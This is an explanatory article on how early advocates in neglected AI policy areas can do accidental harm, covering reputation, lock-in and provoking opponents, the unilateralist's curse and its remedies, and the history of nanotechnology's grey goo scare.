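# Downside risks of entering neglected AI policy areas early

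## What early entry into a neglected policy area means, and what can go wrong

AI safety policy is the attempt to get governments to use laws, testing bodies, reporting duties and hardware controls to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. For most of its short history, very few people worked on it. A policy area is neglected when it receives little money or labour relative to its importance. An early entrant is a person or organisation that starts advocacy in such an area before it has established groups, experts or a reputation.

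Early entrants have more influence than later arrivals. They may draft the first bill a legislator reads on the subject, or be the only specialist an official has met. This is usually an argument for entering early, but early entrants can also do unintended damage that outlasts them.

Much of the writing on this worry comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. The fullest account is *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The organisation is in a slightly awkward position, since it spends much of its effort urging people into neglected areas.

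### Why neglectedness normally counts in favour

The usual argument for working in neglected areas is that returns diminish as more people join. The first few people to work on a social problem get the easy and obvious opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* compares this to picking fruit from a tree, where the first pickers take what they can reach from the ground and each later picker has to climb higher for less.

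The arithmetic is in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which splits the good done by one extra person into three factors to multiply together:

good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra person)

A problem can be assessed by its scale, solvability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. On that assumption, one more person in a field of ten achieves about a hundred times as much as one more person in a field of a thousand, if the problems are otherwise alike.

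Neglectedness is a good sign only if other people have neglected the area for bad reasons. Returns may also increase at very small scales, so that the first efforts in an area achieve less than later ones. *A cause can be too neglected*, a forum post on animal welfare, gives reasons to expect this. Someone who starts work on the welfare of baitfish, for example, has no body of knowledge to build on, no experienced staff to hire, no mentors, and no donors who have heard of the problem. The post treats this as a minor argument, which the value of learning about a new cause can outweigh.

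Set-up work makes an early worker's first years less productive, but not harmful. Early work can do harm because the first people to lobby on an issue change what everyone after them can do, unlike a fruit picker, who leaves the rest of the tree as it was. In its October 2018 announcement, *New article*, 80,000 Hours wrote that someone among the first to focus on a problem has "a disproportionate influence" on the field's reputation, on whether others enter it, and on early decisions with path-dependent effects (effects that last because changing course gets harder with time).

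In the formula, the middle factor is negative if extra effort of a certain kind leaves less of the problem solved. A high neglectedness score then multiplies the loss by a hundred, as it would have multiplied a gain. Neglectedness therefore increases the size of entry's effect but doesn't determine whether that effect is good or bad.

### What counts as harm

Harm here means leaving the world worse than it would have been had the entrant not acted, which can differ from leaving it worse than it was before.

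80,000 Hours illustrates this with a first-year medical student who comes across a badly injured pedestrian, announces that they know first aid, and takes charge. The student appears to help because the patient gets some care. But a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance now doesn't, and without the student, an experienced doctor would have treated the patient. 80,000 Hours concedes that even this simple case is complicated, because the ambulance is now free for someone who may need it more.

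In policy, an adviser who briefs a senator competently still does harm if a better-informed adviser would otherwise have had the meeting, while one who briefs the senator badly may do none if the slot would have gone to someone worse. Neither adviser can observe how the meeting would have gone without them.

Being first can therefore also be a large benefit. Two speakers at the 2018 London meeting of EA Global, an effective altruism conference, called this "positive lock-in". Their example was the first person to talk about developing AI safely. That person may become known for the idea, and others may copy how they talk about it. If the next person would have done it worse, going first changes the course of the whole field for the better. AI safety advocates seem to have had some of this benefit. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that policymakers badly wanted AI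 explained and few people could do it well, so they listened to safety advocates and heard the cautious message along with the explanation. He thinks that advantage has now gone.

### Fragile fields, and six routes to accidental harm

The danger is not equal everywhere. 80,000 Hours uses the term "fragile fields" for those where one actor's mistake can set back everybody, and expects unintended harm to concentrate under these conditions:

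- The field has no existing reputation or direction.
- Feedback is poor, so people cannot tell whether they are succeeding.
- Experts have reached no consensus, and outsiders judge the problem by the people who work on it.
- Another group is in conflict with the field and could use one person's mistake to paint the whole of it in a bad light.
- Uncovering or spreading sensitive information can cause harm.
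- Things are already going unexpectedly well, so that a random shock is more likely to make them worse.

Global health meets few of these conditions. The field is enormous, most people accept it as legitimate, and its workers can often measure success. By contrast, 80,000 Hours writes that transformative AI policy and strategy (policy for AI powerful enough to remake society) "might be the very riskiest" area it recommends. People dispute whether the problem is legitimate, the field's reputation is unsettled, success is hard to measure, and a key goal is to coordinate groups with conflicting interests.

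The article bases that judgment on first principles, not a count of cases, and describes a younger field than today's. A later 80,000 Hours page, *AI policy in the US government*, makes the milder claim that such jobs carry a higher risk of inadvertent harm than most other paths in AI governance.

The six routes by which well-meaning people do accidental harm are these, in the article's order:

1. They take on something difficult and get it wrong through inexperience or poor judgment. This includes the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group goes ahead with something that most of the others think harmful.
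2. They damage the reputation of the whole field. The article's main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the crypto exchange FTX, who said he was earning money in order to give it away and then faced fraud charges in December 2022. A quieter version is a fundraiser who pitches a half-thought-out idea to every sympathetic millionaire, after which those donors take fewer meetings with anyone similar.
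3. They divert money, staff or attention that would have gone somewhere better.
4. They lock in a poor choice. Early on, 80,000 Hours took some easy publicity for "earning to give", the idea of taking a well-paid job in order to donate. It has since issued several statements that most people should not do this, and many people still think it is the organisation's top recommendation.
5. They crowd others out. Once 80,000 Hours announced that it would research careers, it delayed others in the movement from starting similar projects.
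6. They make coordination harder, because each newcomer costs colleagues time and a larger group finds it harder to keep up trust.

The most important ways policy advocacy can do harm are probably mistakes of judgment, damage to reputation and lock-in. A funder who backs the wrong group can switch to a better one next year, but a law stays in force until someone assembles the votes to change it. 80,000 Hours notes that reversing a harmful policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think tank report. Reputation matters because legislators rarely have time to master the subject and so rely on people they trust.

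Another risk is crowding out, which takes a form specific to legislatures. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, a review 80,000 Hours first published in 2023, lists among possible harms "pushing for a given policy to the detriment of a superior policy". It also lists policies that have the opposite of their intended effect, precedents that dangerous actors could later exploit, talk of AI risk that raises tension between states, and the false impression that someone is handling the risks. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a forum post by someone who is glad to work in the field, calls AI governance interventions "obviously high-variance".

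None of the six headings covers provoking opponents, which is odd because so much of the later argument depends on it. It appears only in the conditions for fragility, which include a rival group waiting for a mistake, and in the career review, which warns that drawing attention to a cause can trigger a backlash.

### How AI safety entered policy

- Before 2023: the debate took place mainly among researchers, philosophers and a few small institutes. The worry about early entry was already there. The speakers at EA Global in 2018 named AI policy as an area where it is "much easier to do more harm than good".
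- 2023: in March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Even so, 80,000 Hours saw no large public movement for regulation when it published its review that June.
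- 2024: legislators took up the first frontier AI bills, which place duties on developers of the most capable models. The best known was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September.
- 2025: California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Between the 2024 veto and those signatures, the industry's political money arrived. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), launched in August and by its own account raised $125 million in the second half of the year, according to HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.
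- 2026: a rival group, Public First, with money from the AI developer Anthropic among others, spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections for candidates who favour stricter regulation, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Alex Bores, who wrote the New York law, lost a congressional primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First $15 million for him. In November Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won seats in the House.

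This area is no longer neglected in the ordinary sense. It was neglected when people first shaped it, which is why it is still unclear what harm they did, if any.

### Three claims and the evidence each would need

Leicht writes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the push for a popular AI safety movement is "quite likely to do more harm than good". That judgment could rest on the claim that early entrants damage the field's reputation, that they lock in bad choices, or that they provoke opponents. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, though people often conflate them. For example, a widely admired group can write a bad definition into law, and a persuasive advocate may provoke far more opposition than one whom nobody listens to.

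The claim about reputation is that officials, donors, journalists or potential recruits come to think worse of the whole field because of what one entrant did. Good evidence for it would be worse treatment of people who had no part in the blunder, such as refused meetings or a bill sponsor who withdraws and gives the blunder as the reason. Hostile articles about the entrant would not be enough. The right comparison is with how the same audience would have seen the field if the entrant had stayed out, and that audience would still have heard about the subject from somebody. A researcher might estimate the effect by comparing two legislatures, only one of which dealt with the entrant, or by surveying opinion before and after a dated scandal such as the collapse of FTX.

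Another example from 80,000 Hours shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone's conduct caused a setback. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis found that doctors who washed their hands saved patients' lives, but he quarrelled with his hospital and came to be regarded as a crank. His colleagues dropped the practice for decades. The article attributes much of this to his poor communication and bad relations with colleagues. That may be right, but he also had no germ theory to explain his results, and a more tactful man might have failed too.

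Lock-in requires more evidence. The early choice must have lasted, it must have been worse than an available alternative, and it must have lasted because it came first, not because people still judged it reasonable. The best sign is a failed attempt to correct the choice. Earning to give fits fairly well. 80,000 Hours reports that it repeatedly disowned its emphasis on the idea and that people still associated the two, though it gives no survey data. For a statute, the equivalent would be an amendment that most informed people supported but that failed because agencies and companies had already adapted to the old text. The relevant comparison is with the choice that later, better-informed people would have made from a clean start, which would sometimes have been the same.

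Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegal fentanyl drove deaths up through 2022. 80,000 Hours uses this case as a warning about AI regulation. It is a fair warning that threats can change, but it is an example of lock-in only if the early laws also stood in the way of better ones.

The obvious evidence that early advocates provoked their opponents is timing and targets. Leading the Future launched a year after the fight over SB 1047 and spent its money against the author of a state AI safety law. But companies with the same money at stake might have responded the same way to a binding rule from anybody. HR NEWS traces the network's design to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had already spent tens of millions of dollars in the 2024 elections in a fight that had nothing to do with AI safety. Fairshake then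 spent $166 million in the 2026 cycle, by NDTV Profit's count, well over the total for either AI network. So a rich industry facing regulation will organise like this even without early AI safety advocates to provoke it. Early advocacy may still have made the opposition come sooner or hit harder than it would have against a later and better-prepared campaign, but showing that would take a comparison between places where advocates moved early and places where they waited.

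Opponents can also provoke a backlash against themselves, which should be subtracted from any estimate of the damage they do. Two-thirds of voters in the November exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI super PACs were already changing tactics before the vote as they met bipartisan hostility. Most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) interprets the results as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's donors. That interpretation should be discounted somewhat, because the same article describes national conditions that strongly favored Democrats that year, and 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, many of them in safe seats.

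## The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful initiative to go ahead when any one of several well-meaning people can launch it on their own judgment. Whoever launches it is probably the person who has misjudged it most. The Oxford researchers Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas named and described the problem in a 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, and revised the paper for a journal as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Some people later used the curse as a reason not to lobby on AI.

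"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives Australia's rabbits as a historical example. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have brought wild rabbits into the country, and almost nobody had. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England for a touch of home and some hunting. They multiplied until they were destroying large areas of farmland. Austin didn't need his neighbours' agreement, so it made no difference how many of them would have advised against it.

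### The model and its numbers

Suppose N people share a goal and each could carry out the same initiative alone. The initiative's true value, V*, may be positive or negative, and nobody knows which. Each person forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, d, independent of everyone else's error. Each acts if their estimate is above zero.

Now take an initiative that is harmful, so that V* is below zero. Someone acts wrongly if their error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means that d is greater than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that one person acts wrongly is then

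p = 1 − F(−V*)

The initiative fails to happen only if all N people hold back. Their errors are independent, so the chance of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

For example, suppose errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1. The initiative's harm is then about the size of a typical error. F(1) is about 0.84, so one person working alone wrongly acts 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so somebody acts 58% of the time. The last column below repeats the calculation for an initiative that is twice as bad.

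| People who could act (N) | Chance that someone acts, V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts, V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

As the number of actors who could each take an initiative alone grows, the probability that at least one of them does so approaches 100%, unless the initiative is so bad that even the largest possible error in judging its value could not make it look good.

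No one in this example is selfish or leans towards optimism. The bias exists only at the level of the group, because the outcome depends on the highest of N estimates, which tends to be too high. The group rarely misses a good initiative. If V* is +1, there is only about a one in ten thousand chance that all five people will be too pessimistic to act.

The unilateralist's curse has the same structure as the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the one with the highest estimate wins, so the winner often pays too much. A careful bidder asks what the item would be worth if everyone else had valued it lower, and bids that smaller amount, a practice called bid shading. The difference is that a bidder wants a good purchase for herself, while a unilateralist wants to do good for everyone.

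### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, when any member of a group can act alone for the common good, each should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias toward acting. They describe three ways to follow it.

The obvious remedy is for the people who could act to talk to one another first. If they pool their evidence, they may come to agree, and if they don't, they can still act on the average of their estimates. But this takes time, they may not know of one another, and sometimes telling others is itself the risky act. People also still disagree after everyone has heard all the evidence.

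Another remedy is for each person to discount their own estimate, as a careful bidder does in an auction, by asking what the initiative is worth given that they are the most enthusiastic person who could do it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before someone acts on it. The threshold is zero for one person alone, 0.54 when there are two people, and 1 when there are four.

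These figures depend on several assumptions. The true value of initiatives follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in people's estimates. Everyone also knows how many others there are, that their errors are independent, and that they are all using the same threshold. Under those conditions, four people who each act only on an estimate of at least 1 will carry out an initiative worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if they act on any positive estimate. However, they will also miss an initiative worth +0.5 about 23% of the time, compared with about 1%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can make such calculations in practice, since real initiatives rarely have a value that anyone can quantify.

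The remaining way is for people to keep their own beliefs but defer to the group in how they act. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Principle of Conformity" describes this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Its first example is a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person may act, and only if they think the initiative is good. The rule works because it leaves only one person able to act, but it gives no protection if that person has poor judgment, and nobody is likely to adopt it. A majority vote does much better because it follows the middle estimate, which one wild guess can't move far.

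For five people with the same errors as before, the rules compare like this:

| Rule for five people | Harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (V* = +1) fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| Only the tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 1% |

A real vote requires the people concerned to find one another and agree to abide by the result. When that is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining the vote and acting only if a majority would be in favour. People who overestimate how many others agree with them will get this wrong, but the habit still restrains those who know they are unusually keen. If institutions already exist to settle the matter, people can defer to them. Scientists have also created a procedure when they lacked one. In 1974, American microbiologists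 agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its dangers together, and they kept to this until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

Deciding who should have a vote is harder. The simplest electorate is everyone who could carry out the initiative, but Bostrom and colleagues note that this may skew the result, because some people can't act now only because they decided long ago that the initiative was a bad idea and never acquired the means. In AI policy, a researcher who thought lobbying unwise in 2018 would have no contacts in a legislature today. A vote among people with contacts would exclude that researcher and so lean towards lobbying. However, someone who intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote.

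### How well policy advocacy fits

The curse applies to actions one person can take alone. An advocate can publish an open letter, brief a legislator, stage a protest or persuade one sympathetic member to introduce a bill, but passing a law in most American states takes two chambers and a governor. *Vetocracy, the costs of vetos and inaction*, from the CGO, a research centre in Utah, cites work that compares the United States with 22 peer nations by the number of elected bodies that can block change.

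The curse should be strongest for harm that comes from the attempt itself, such as damaging a field's reputation or provoking opponents. It should be weaker for bad statutory text, because other people must approve the text first. Their approval is only a partial safeguard, though. Legislators who know little about AI may rely on the advocate who drafted the bill, in which case their approval adds no independent judgment.

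Bostrom and colleagues mostly have in mind a single irreversible act, such as publishing the design of a weapon. Lobbying can usually be reversed, because a sponsor can withdraw a bill and an organisation can apologise. Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to persist in a milder form even then, because people spend effort on undoing the mistake or get into a tug-of-war over it. Advocacy is also repeated, and the formula leaves out the added harm because it counts only whether anybody acts. With twenty people and V* at −1, about three of them will misjudge the initiative and act, and three clumsy briefings probably do more damage than one.

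The model also assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out, which fits policy advocacy badly. A former committee lawyer and a newcomer could take the same proposal to the same office and get opposite results. Two people who disagree about whether to go ahead may therefore each be right about their own case, and a lawyer who deferred to a majority of newcomers would be making a mistake. However, people who rely on their own judgment instead may misjudge their own competence, and the model does not correct for that.

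People who work on AI safety often read the same essays and take money from the same funders, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If everyone made exactly the same error, the curse would disappear, because five people would be no more likely to act wrongly than one. But shared errors also make the remedies less effective. Suppose that half of the variance in each person's error is common to all five. The chance that somebody carries out the harmful initiative then falls from 58% to about 41%, while the chance that a majority votes for it rises from 3% to about 11%. In a close-knit field, a vote is therefore somewhat less necessary and much less effective.

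Finally, everyone in the model wants the same thing. That is roughly true of people who came to AI policy through effective altruism, but not of AI policy as a whole, where companies and campaigners about present-day harms want different outcomes. A company that lobbies against a bill safety advocates support may have estimated the bill's effects accurately and still prefer that it fail. Deferring to a majority that includes such a company would not make anyone's estimate more accurate. Even within the field, an advocate whose salary depends on being active has a reason to think activity worthwhile. This would make harmful action more likely, but it is an individual bias that would exist even with only one actor.

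### Who counts towards N

N is the number of people who could act, including everyone who has thought about it and decided not to, so the curse can apply to a neglected field even if few people are active in it. A field may be empty because nobody has noticed it, or because twenty competent people looked at it and each concluded that entering would do harm. In the second case, the first person to enter is the most optimistic of the twenty-one who considered it.

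Where few people have the means to act, N really is small and the curse is weak. Each mistake is likely to do more harm, however, because the person who makes it has more influence over the field. With V* at −1, somebody acts wrongly 29% of the time in a field where two people could act, and 97% of the time in one where twenty could. Assuming for simplicity that one person's influence, and so the damage from a mistake, is inversely proportional to the number of people, a mistake does ten times as much damage in the small field, and the expected loss there is about three times as large. The factor of ten is only an assumption, but the general pattern doesn't depend on it, because P can't rise above 100% and the damage from one mistake has no such limit.

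The unilateralist's curse is worst in a field where few people work but many could enter at any moment. AI policy before 2023 may have been close to this, since any well-known AI researcher could have written a newspaper article about extinction or asked for a meeting with a senator. Someone thinking of entering such a field would want to know how many others had the same idea and dropped it, and why. This is usually hard to find out, because people rarely announce that they have decided not to do something.

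### Objections and replies

Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear the world would be better if people in the past had followed the principle of conformity, because much of what now counts as progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. In the working paper, they admit that under the principle Galileo should apparently have heeded the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. They dropped Galileo from the journal version but kept Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have lost an imagined vote among those officials and, under the principle, should have stayed quiet.

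They have several replies:

- People may remember the successes better than the failures, so that history looks kinder to mavericks than it was.
- The electorate in Ellsberg's case was too narrow. If the imagined vote had included the American public, he might have won it.
- Other pressures, such as deference to authority, may have held people back so strongly that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of independent action.
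- Past mavericks may have been lucky. If their gambles were all in effect one bet on science and innovation, that bet could have paid off even though it was unwise when they made it.

According to the working paper, the last two replies lead to different advice. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting a habit of deference, removing the curse helps only where that habit has gone, and otherwise makes things worse. This matters for AI policy because a field that already worries a lot about its reputation may be very deferential. The paper also grants that the principle could help powerful groups stick together, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to fall apart whenever one boss loses patience.

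Hornbein takes the historical argument further in the forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. His examples of people who did good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor whom 80,000 Hours uses as a warning about bad communication. He argues that independent action will always face resistance because people conform by reflex and are loyal to their friends, and institutions punish dissent. He thinks the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the harms in most areas, and that where caution is right, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger. He concludes that anyone who wants to stop someone from acting alone should point to a specific harm rather than a general rule.

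The best reply came from a commenter on the essay, who pointed out that the curse assumes a common goal. Galileo and the Church did not share one, nor did Ellsberg and many of the officials who kept the secret, nor did Schindler and Tubman and their opponents. These cases show that it can be right to defy people with bad aims, but they have little bearing on a disagreement among five people who all want AI to be safe and have made different estimates. Hornbein's practical advice still holds. "Other people could have done this and didn't" is weak evidence compared with "the committee chair has told two groups that she will stop taking meetings if the letter goes out".

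Another commenter argued that majority voting, one of the remedies, is accurate because people have thought separately, and they will stop doing so in a community that discourages dissent. The commenter suggested thinking unilaterally and acting multilaterally, which is close to the slogan in the original paper.

A more technical objection is that the curse affects only people who reason badly. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another forum post, applies a result from the theory of jury voting. Suppose several scientists must each decide whether to write a risky paper, and each has a private impression of whether it would be good, which is right 75% of the time. A scientist's decision matters only if nobody else writes the paper. If the others are all following their impressions, their silence means that those impressions are all unfavorable. With three scientists, one favorable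 impression against two unfavorable ones makes the paper only 25% likely to be good, so a rational scientist would not write it. Everyone following their own impression is therefore not an equilibrium, because a scientist could do better by being the only one to change strategy.

Always staying silent is not an equilibrium either. If everyone did that, the others' silence would give a scientist no information, so one with a good impression of the paper should write it. The solution is for each scientist with a good impression to write it with some probability. With fifteen scientists who would want the paper written if it were more likely good than bad, that probability is about 15%.

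This removes the most alarming feature of the curse, since the chance that a harmful paper is published no longer climbs towards 100% as the group grows. But by the post's formulas, fifteen rational scientists still publish a harmful paper 43% of the time and fail to publish a good one 18% of the time. If the two kinds of paper are equally common, the group is wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 25% if any one of them decides alone and about 2% under a majority vote, which the post recommends. The post clarifies the original paper more than it rebuts it, because the paper's remedies already included discounting one's own estimate.

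Whether real people reason this way depends on the setting. The post cites a study that found firms bidding in federal auctions impressively rational, but laboratory subjects do worse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces the results of an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which the average bid was 3.78, when a fully rational bidder would have offered about 3. In a version that tempted people to bid too low, the average was 0.74, when they should have offered about 1. When nothing tempted them to bid too high or too low, they were almost exactly right. Advocates are probably more like the laboratory subjects than the firms, because they may never learn what harm a meeting did, whereas a firm that overpays finds out from its accounts.

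In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often manage the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. An entrepreneur with an idea that most people think worthless will probably fail, but society gains from having many people try. Armstrong writes that the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions.

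Armstrong's examples are mainly of people who release a technology. People who lobby about it are in a different position, because a proposed AI law goes through hearings, amendments and votes, which screen a bill roughly as trials screen a drug. By his reasoning, this screening is a reason to let more proposals into the process. The exception is harm that happens before the screening can work. If an early proposal convinces a legislator that everyone in the field is a crank, committee hearings can still fix the proposal's bad definitions, but they can't restore the legislator's goodwill.

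### The spoiler case

The curse also works in reverse. When an initiative needs everyone's agreement, any member of the group can block it, so the outcome depends on the most pessimistic one. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would have released if every object in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, whether out of national interest or an honest belief that it would do harm. Some effective altruists call this problem the bureaucrat's curse.

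The arithmetic is the same with the sign changed. A person wrongly thinks a good initiative harmful with probability F(−V*), and it goes ahead only if nobody makes that mistake, so the chance that someone blocks it is

1 − (1 − F(−V*))^N

If V* is +1 and errors are as before, a group of five in which each person has a veto will block a good initiative 58% of the time, and a group of ten will block it 82% of the time. Under the principle of conformity, people should then be less willing to object. By symmetry with the earlier thresholds, each member of a group of four should use their veto only if they estimate the value to be below −1.

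Funding rules that stop harmful projects can easily block good ones. Suppose that five funders are considering a new policy group and that any of them could pay for it in full. A harmful group then needs only one funder to say yes, and with V* at −1 at least one will do so 58% of the time. Now suppose that the group needs money from all five, or that each funder drops a project as soon as another objects. A harmful group will almost never be funded, but a good one with V* at +1 will fail 58% of the time. Adding a sixth funder makes a harmful group more likely to be funded in the first arrangement and a good group more likely to fail in the second.

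The number of formal vetoes can differ from the number of actual ones. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of work on AI risk, recommended grants to a separate foundation, Good Ventures, which made the final decision. Formally, either could stop a project. But a commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum thread about grants for AI policy, wrote that Good Ventures had almost never rejected a recommendation. If so, only one body was really exercising judgment, and the number of vetoes in the formula was closer to one than to two. Conversely, a funder with no formal power over its peers has a veto in practice if they feel it would be irresponsible to go ahead after it has raised a serious concern.

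Majority rule would help in both cases. If most of the five funders thought a project harmful, none would fund it. If most thought it good, those in favour would fund it and the others would not try to stop them. If the funders' errors are independent, this reduces both kinds of mistake to 3%. An outvoted opponent would only have to refrain from blocking the project, and could still decline to contribute and argue that it is a bad idea. A single dominant funder avoids both curses, since N is 1, but still makes its own mistakes. In the running example, it would back 16% of the harmful projects and refuse 16% of the good ones.

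## How grey goo affected nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, is the obvious case for examining how one vivid idea could hurt a whole field. One of its founders described how the technology might destroy life on Earth. Other people made the scenario famous as "grey goo", a name he came to regret. Muehlhauser (2017) reviewed this history for Open Philanthropy in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, choosing his cases partly because they resembled the small field then studying risks from advanced AI.

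### From a warning to a catchphrase

K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986, while he was a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its central idea was the molecular assembler, a hypothetical robot about the size of a bacterium that would build products by joining individual molecules. An assembler could also build another assembler, so sixty rounds of doubling would turn one machine into about a billion billion. Such rapid copying makes the idea both attractive and dangerous. A machine that carried its own instructions, moved about and used living matter as raw material might copy itself without limit. Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that would spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

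In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he deliberately included the grey goo scenario because he feared readers would be so taken with cures for cancer and an end to fossil fuels that they would ignore the downsides.

The scenario reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in *Wired* magazine. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled that he had read Drexler's book in the 1980s and mostly remembered its utopian vision. Physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, after a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules was now practical. Joy inferred that assemblers were quite likely within 20 years, and he wrote that grey goo could follow from "a simple laboratory accident". This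 was a large leap, because a circuit made of molecules is very far from a machine that copies itself. He wanted researchers to give up work on self-replicating technologies altogether. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that such technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in November 2002, with swarms of tiny evolving robots that attack people. Two months later the ETC Group, a small environmental organisation run from Winnipeg, published an 80-page report calling for a moratorium on nanotechnology research until safety protocols existed. ETC had set grey goo aside and worried instead about toxic nanomaterials and about "green goo" made from living things, which can already reproduce, although *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's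 little helpers* (Phillips, 2003) grouped it with Joy and Crichton. Researchers had reason to take the group seriously. Under an earlier name it had coined the word "terminator" for Monsanto's technique of making seeds sterile, and the outcry led Monsanto to drop its plans to sell the technology.

### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had won a Nobel prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-like carbon molecules. He was also a leading advocate of a national research programme in nanotechnology. He thought assemblers were physically impossible, and had argued this in *Scientific American* in 2001. In December 2003 the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between him and Drexler. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange.

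Smalley originally objected that to put an atom in its place, an assembler would also have to control all the other atoms in the reaction. He argued that the fingers needed for this would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. In the process he called mechanosynthesis, a device would hold a reactive molecule in the right position and bring it up to another, and the atoms inside would stay bonded to their neighbours as in ordinary chemistry.

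Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction. Getting the right one takes something like an enzyme, he argued, and the enzymes known to biology work in water, where nobody can make steel or silicon. Drexler thought precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that engineers could choose reactions that worked reliably. Smalley expected the list of reliable reactions to be "very, very short".

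They also accused each other of endangering the field. Smalley believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology, and he ended by saying Drexler had "scared our children". Drexler wrote that false assurances of impossibility would eventually fail and expose Smalley's colleagues to a destructive backlash. The New Atlantis (2004), whose account favoured Drexler, concluded that the two had talked past each other.

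### The correction of 2004

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming robots. Simple robot arms, supplied with purified raw materials, could work in fixed positions inside a factory that can't move on its own. An arm taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb taken out of its socket, according to the Institute of Physics press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). Output could still grow exponentially, because factories can make parts for more factories.

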